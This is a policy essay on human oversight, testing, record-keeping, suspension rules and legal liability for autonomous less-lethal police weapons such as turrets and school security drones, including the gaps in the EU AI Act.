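The first requirement is that the weapon fires only when a person acts to fire it. It must not fire if the operator doesn't respond, the operator faints or the screen freezes. The operator can then refuse a shot by doing nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Operators will probably approve more shots if refusing one means opening a menu and typing a reason.

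Each approval should cover one person and one shot, and expire after a second or two. Otherwise a turret that waits for a clean shot could act on an outdated judgement. The approval should also lapse if a bystander steps into the line of fire. With these limits, an operator in a fast-moving fight may have to press the button several times and may miss the only moment when a shot would have helped.

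### When the signal drops

A weapon that needs approval to fire can't start firing if it loses the operator's signal, because the approval can't reach it. Losing the signal is dangerous when the weapon fires unless someone vetoes the shot, when it is acting on an earlier authorisation, or when a shock is already in progress. In these cases, the weapon should need a continuous signal from the operator and stop within a fraction of a second of losing it.

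The drawback is that an attacker with a radio jammer can disarm the machine. Encryption doesn't prevent this, since it protects a link from takeover but not from noise. Ordinary buildings can also disrupt the link. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that the school drones use encrypted links, but questions how reliable the signal will be inside steel-frame buildings.

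Stopping the machine when its signal fails is better than letting it carry on alone, which would allow anyone with a jammer to turn a supervised weapon into one that nobody could call off. Cables for fixed devices and a second radio channel for drones can make signal loss less likely. Losing the signal should also raise an alarm that sends people to the site, so people have to be available to go.

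### Ending a shock, and deciding on another

An operator who is already watching could cut off a shock about 0.7 seconds after seeing that something is wrong, sparing the person most of a five-second shock. A good way to build this is with a switch that the operator must keep holding for the shock to continue. Industrial robots often use a three-position version, which stops the robot if the operator either lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person may do either. The drawback is that an operator's thumb will occasionally slip and free a dangerous person early. An override is much less useful for impact projectiles and gas, because nobody can stop them after they are released.

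Each further shock should require a new decision by the operator, made after the current has stopped. Suppose again that the software wrongly detects resistance after 80 percent of shocks, which without a cap would mean an average of five shocks. Even an operator who rejects only four in ten of those false detections would cut the chance of another shock to 48 percent and the average to about 1.9 shocks. The person being shocked may use the pause to get up and attack somebody, so the operator should already be watching when the current ends.

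### A stop control on the scene

The people in the room often know things the operator doesn't. A teacher may recognise the "intruder" as a parent, and a nurse may see that a man is having a seizure. They need a direct way to stop the machine, such as a wall button or handset, because a phone call to a control room can take longer than the whole encounter. The radio call did not stop the Gettysburg's officers, who had to give an order first.

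An attacker can also press a wall button, or force a hostage to press it. Giving the control only to staff reduces that risk, but then a relative or passer-by who may understand the situation best can't stop the weapon. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone stop it, and let a remote operator restore it only after viewing the scene and deciding that the stop was malicious. An attacker could still gain several seconds with the weapon off. Pranksters could also tie up the operator, so the system should record who pressed the button if it can.

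### Surrendering to a machine

Someone facing an officer can usually surrender by raising their hands or dropping whatever they are holding. A machine has to offer the same chance, so its warning must state what to do and its operator must notice when the person does it. People seem to find a surrender harder to notice than an attack. In *Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality*, participants were much faster to fire at an attacker than to press a safety button when someone surrendered. An operator may therefore need more time to see that a shot has become unnecessary than that one is justified.

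Software could cancel an approval at any plausible sign of surrender, including sitting down, backing away or shouting "OK". It should accept many signs, because some people can't raise their arms or are carrying a child. A man told to drop a knife has to move the hand that holds it, which may look like the start of an attack. Nobody can surrender during a five-second shock, so neither the software nor the operator should judge compliance by what the person does in that time.

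Some people will fake surrender to gain time. Mistaking a fake surrender for a real one is an acceptable risk when only the machine is in danger. But if a bystander is within reach, the bystander could be seriously injured, so the operator may have to keep the weapon aimed and wait for the next movement.

### How many machines one person can watch

Suppose one operator covers 50 cameras that each send two alerts an hour. At 11.4 seconds per alert, as in the slow case, the operator spends 19 minutes of each hour on alerts. If the alerts arrive at random, nearly a third will come while the operator is busy with another. With five cameras, the share is about 3 percent.

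Once a real encounter begins, one person should control one armed machine. Mithril's arrangement comes close. DroneXL reports that Mithril's drones launch in waves of three, and Government Technology reports that each response team has 11 members. Four fly drones, while others track the attacker, direct the pilots or talk to teachers and students. The company planned only four teams for all of Texas, assuming that more than four attacks would never happen at once. A team of that size is expensive, so a buyer who hoped to replace guards with cameras will save much less than expected.

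Too few alerts are also a problem, because an operator who sees one real threat a year will find it hard to stay alert. Regular drills would help, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The drills should include many cases where the right answer is to do nothing. Heusler and Sutter gave police cadets 90 minutes of training in where to look and what to look for. The cadets then made more correct decisions to shoot at an armed man, but the training made no considerable difference to how well they held fire when a man pulled out a wallet or a passport.

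## Testing, reporting and responsibility

Limits, approval buttons and operator drills might each work separately but fail in combination, so somebody has to test the whole system before it is used near the public. UN Human Rights sets out duties for this, some firmer than others. States "shall" carry out a legal review before they buy a less-lethal weapon, to check whether any domestic or international rule would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. A review could therefore allow a turret in a locked vault but not in a railway station.

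As part of the review, states "should" have the weapon's effects tested independently of the manufacturer. The tests should cover every reasonably likely use, with particular attention to people who may be especially vulnerable. A school that buys drones to stop gunmen would also need tests of how they respond to a student with a knife, because the company's founder has said the drones could intervene in that situation. Manufacturers should release all their medical studies, name the experts who worked on the safety analysis, and disclose which of those experts they have paid to promote the product.

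Under the guidance, states that have bought a weapon "shall" monitor how police use it and what it does to people, and "should" publish national figures on deaths and serious injuries for each type of weapon. Making police document every use is only something states "should consider". A country could therefore follow all the firm duties and know how many people its police had injured, but not how many they had shot.

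### Three thousand uses

Suppose a seller reports that a drone has shocked 200 people and seriously injured none of them. If the true risk of serious injury is p per use, the chance of n uses in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n. With 200 uses, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, or about one in 67.

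| People hit, none seriously injured | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 14 (the number in the 30-second TASER 10 trial) | About 1 in 5 |
| 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 1,200 | 1 in 400 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Bozeman's 2009 study found that roughly one in 400 people were seriously injured when officers fired Tasers at them. A seller therefore needs about 1,200 uses without a serious injury to show that a machine is no worse per person hit. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such uses, and police in England and Wales take about eleven months to fire Tasers that many times.

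A single serious injury doesn't have to end the trial. It raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the seller needs about 4,700 uses in total instead of 3,000, or about 6,300 if there are two injuries. The buyer should fix these rules in advance, because a seller who restarts the count after every injury will eventually get 3,000 uses without one by luck. A longer trial that allows a few injuries is also fairer to a good product, since a weapon that seriously injures one person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 uses without an injury.

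Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count at zero, so a company that updates every month would never complete it. A workable compromise is to restart the count only when an update changes how the system selects people, aims or sets the dose.

The calculation also assumes that future targets will resemble past ones. If one person in ten has a heart condition, 3,000 uses include only about 300 such people. Even if none of them was seriously injured, the upper bound on that group's risk of serious injury is one in 100.

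### Dummies and simulations

Mithril's school drones, which the company markets as Campus Guardian Angel, have no record of use on people from which to calculate an injury rate. Another 10,000 flights into a mannequin would add no data to that calculation.

In Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026), the company's co-founder, Justin Marston, compares the drones to fire sprinklers. Unlike sprinklers, which engineers can test with a real fire, the drones can't be tested by staging a real school shooting. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach rests on assumptions about attacks that don't match reality. For example, several teachers may press their alert buttons at once, and the gunman may have moved on before anyone locates him. A simulation built on the company's assumptions would repeat any mistake in them.

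Dummies are still the right way to test hard limits. A tester can stand one near a drop, make it crouch just after the shot, or measure how much current two drones deliver together. Simulation can then run thousands of combinations of fog, crowds and staircases that would take too long to build. Failing these tests is a good reason to reject the system, but passing them only shows that it handles the situations the testers thought of.

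Some tests need real people but no working weapon. It would be unethical to shock wheelchair users to measure their injuries, but they can safely move around in front of a disarmed turret while testers check whether it would have fired. Human Rights Watch describes an AI model that made an error about somebody travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it treated wheelchairs as moving forwards. Adding more data increased the model's confidence in the wrong result. Testers should also recruit deaf people, people who don't speak the language of the warning, and people who carry canes, which software could mistake for guns.

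### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system monitors real encounters with its weapon disconnected and records what it would have done, while officers decide as usual. The officers must not see its output, or they may start to follow it.

Unlike armed trials, silent trials can show when a shot would have been unnecessary. For example, a man the software would have shocked might talk to an officer for ten minutes and walk home. Encounters where officers did use force are harder to interpret, since the officers may have been wrong to use it. Independent reviewers should judge footage of those encounters without knowing what the software chose.

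These trials also produce large numbers quickly. In the railway station example, nine in ten people flagged were real threats only once the false-positive rate fell to 0.001 percent. Showing a rate that low requires scanning about 300,000 harmless people without a false alarm, three times the crowd in the example. But each person can count only once. At a school with 1,700 students, each passing the cameras 1,800 times a year, the software would scan about three million passes. If it never flagged anybody, that would show only that fewer than about one student in 570 is someone it would wrongly flag, and the next year's intake might include one, such as a boy on metal crutches.

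A silent trial provides little evidence about missed attacks, because real attackers are rare. It can't show how people react when a turret swings towards them, or whether the software would classify a man's writhing after the first shock as resistance. It also involves filming many people without their consent. Human Rights Watch argues that collecting data on this scale to develop and test autonomous weapons is an arbitrary interference with privacy. Deleting footage of everyone the software didn't flag would help protect privacy, but reviewers then couldn't check that footage for missed threats.

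The most practical route to authorisation is probably to test the weapon and its targeting software separately. A remote-controlled version, with a human deciding on each shot, can provide the 3,000 uses and show how badly the weapon injures the people it hits. A silent trial can show whom the software would have targeted. Neither tests a machine that selects and fires by itself, so the first autonomous uses would still be an experiment on the public. They should take place at one site, with a trained operator watching.

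### The record of each shot

When someone is injured, UN Human Rights calls for a report with enough detail to judge whether the force was necessary and proportionate. The report should cover the circumstances, any attempts to avoid force, the weapon, how and why it was used, and the effect and consequences. It should also state whether the force was lawful and what lessons follow. All deaths and injuries should be reported without delay to an independent authority, even when nobody suspects wrongdoing.

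An officer can write most of that from memory. With a machine, the information exists only if the designer decided to save it.

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Video, sound and distance, from first detection until medical aid arrives |
| Classification | Every label and confidence score, the software version, and the rule that allowed the shot |
| Limits | The reading for each hard limit at the moment of firing |
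| Warning | The words, language, volume and time |
| Human action | Who was on duty, what the screen showed, and when they approved, vetoed or did nothing |
| Dose | Rounds, darts, seconds of current or grams of irritant, and where each landed |
| Outcome | Injuries found at the scene, in hospital and a month later |
| Medical aid | The time from the shot to the arrival of someone able to treat the person |

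Recording has to start early because US courts now consider the whole encounter, not only the last two seconds before force is used. The log must include the rule the system applied as well as its confidence score, since a score of 90 percent does not by itself justify firing. The system should also log the occasions when it nearly fired but did not.

People have to supply part of the record. UN Human Rights wants figures broken down by age, sex, disability and ethnic group where possible, and software that guesses these from video would add its own errors to the statistics. Someone also has to call the hospital to find out about injuries.

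An outside body should receive a copy of the log immediately, in a format it can read without the manufacturer's help. The injured person should also be able to get a copy.

### When to suspend a system

Any of the following should stop the system at once, before anyone has worked out who was at fault:

- A projectile, dart or canister hits somebody's head or neck.
- The system fires at a child.
- Somebody dies or suffers a serious injury, which UN Human Rights defines as one that is potentially life-threatening or life-changing.
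- The system fires when a hard limit should have blocked it.
- A stop command fails.
- Part of the log is missing.

The last item removes the incentive to lose an embarrassing recording. Another trigger is a finding by a human reviewer that the person posed no imminent threat.

A police force suspends an officer who shoots a child. If an autonomous system shoots a child, the force should stop every unit running the same software, because they all have the same fault. It should also stop them whenever a shot hits someone's head. If that happens once in 500 shots, a fleet that fires 3,000 times a year would stop about six times. The stops would be justified even though they would be expensive and people would complain that one freak accident had shut down 200 turrets.

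Suspension can sometimes be limited to the software. If it chose the wrong person, the agency could go back to remote control while engineers investigate, but if the round flew off course, the weapon itself has to come out of service. Neither the agency nor the manufacturer should be able to lift a suspension alone, because both have an interest in ending it early.

### Who answers for a wrongful shot

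Suppose a police turret outside an American stadium mistakes an umbrella for a rifle. An operator has two seconds to veto the shot but does not, and the shot blinds a 15-year-old in one eye.

The family could sue the operator for violating the child's constitutional rights. However, qualified immunity protects state and local officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. It protected the officers who shocked Carl Bryan and Ronald Armstrong. With a new kind of weapon there would be no similar earlier case, so the first operators would probably be immune. A court may also grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, in which case the law would still not be clearly established for the next victim.

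Cities and counties don't have qualified immunity, but a victim suing one must show that an official policy or custom caused the violation. This is often difficult when an officer acted on impulse. It might be easier with a machine, because somebody wrote its firing rule in advance and a police chief approved it, but no court has settled the point. The city would answer that its policy was to shoot only at real threats and that the machine had departed from it. Test results showing how often the software mistakes umbrellas for rifles would then be important evidence.

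The manufacturer could face a product-liability claim for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Human Rights Watch is pessimistic about such claims because US law generally protects defence contractors. A supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This legal defence is much easier to apply to a missile built to a federal order than to an off-the-shelf turret bought by a city.

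Makers of police weapons have lost product liability cases. In Fontenot v. Taser International (2013), which followed the death of a 17-year-old, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the company had negligently failed to warn users about the risk to the heart. The court ordered a new trial on damages. Manufacturers can respond with longer warnings, which pass some of the responsibility to the officer. That should work less well for an autonomous weapon, because no officer is there to heed the warning when the weapon fires. In the EU, a 2024 directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

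Under the UN's 1990 principles, commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known that officers under their command were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to prevent, suppress or report it. Human Rights Watch thinks this rule works badly for machines because a commander often can't foresee what an autonomous system will do, particularly if nobody can trace how it reaches its outputs, and can't punish it afterwards. Together with the obstacles to suing programmers and manufacturers, this creates what Human Rights Watch calls an accountability gap, so a person may lose an eye without anyone being provably at fault.

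The objection is strongest for the first wrongful shot. By the fifth, the log shows a pattern, so a commander who leaves the system running knows what it does. The commander can prevent a sixth by switching the machine off, without needing to punish it.

Sinclair proposes closing the gap with strict civil liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices, so that compensation would not depend on proving fault. He quotes the legal scholar Michael Bourbonniere, who would hold those who choose to use such robots accountable however good the programming was. Most victims of less-lethal weapons survive, so strict liability for these weapons should also cover injuries such as a blinded eye.

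Human Rights Watch raises two good objections to holding programmers and manufacturers liable. Programmers and manufacturers have limited control over how others use the weapon, and operators may use it more freely if they expect somebody else to bear the cost. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares such liability to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison is imperfect because manufacturers can update a system's software after selling it. Both objections still support making the agency liable first, since it chose the site and switched the system on, and letting it recover money from the manufacturer by contract. If the log is missing, the court should presume that the shot was wrongful.

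Compensation doesn't satisfy people who want someone punished, because a city's insurer can compensate someone for a lost eye without any individual facing a consequence. Requiring a named official to sign each authorisation and answer personally for ignoring a suspension trigger would partly close this gap. Comparing the machine with an ideal system of police accountability would be wrong, given the outcomes of the Bryan and Armstrong cases.

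### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, imposes many of these duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and report serious incidents. But Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not mention weapons or the use of force. Its law-enforcement entries cover lie detectors, profiling, and software that assesses the reliability of evidence or the risk that somebody will commit a crime or become the victim of one. A separate entry covers software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches police. Software that decides when to fire a less-lethal weapon may therefore fall outside the high-risk category.

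The entry that covers assessing "the risk of a natural person offending" also mentions personality traits and past criminal behaviour, which suggests that its drafters had longer-term forecasts in mind than a turret's prediction of an attack. A lawyer could still reasonably argue that the turret is assessing that risk.

The Act covers face recognition more clearly. Remote biometric identification is on its high-risk list regardless of who uses it, so the most expensive version of PaintCam Eve, a Slovenian product, would probably count as high-risk because it compares faces with a database. The cheaper versions, which wouldn't recognise anyone, might not. The Act also bans police from identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, that ban took effect in February 2025. It would stop most police turrets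 from searching a crowd for a particular face, but it wouldn't stop them from firing at anyone who seems to be holding a gun.

Even for listed systems, most of the duties have not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in preparing technical standards, and postponed the start of the high-risk duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but this exclusion does not cover ordinary police weapons.

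The Commission could add police weapons to the high-risk list without new legislation. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas, which include law enforcement, and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Firing a weapon at someone surely poses as much risk as ranking emergency calls, a use on the list. In the first annual review, the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), many member states saw no need to change the list yet, mainly because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply. An armed home camera without face recognition fits none of the eight areas, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.
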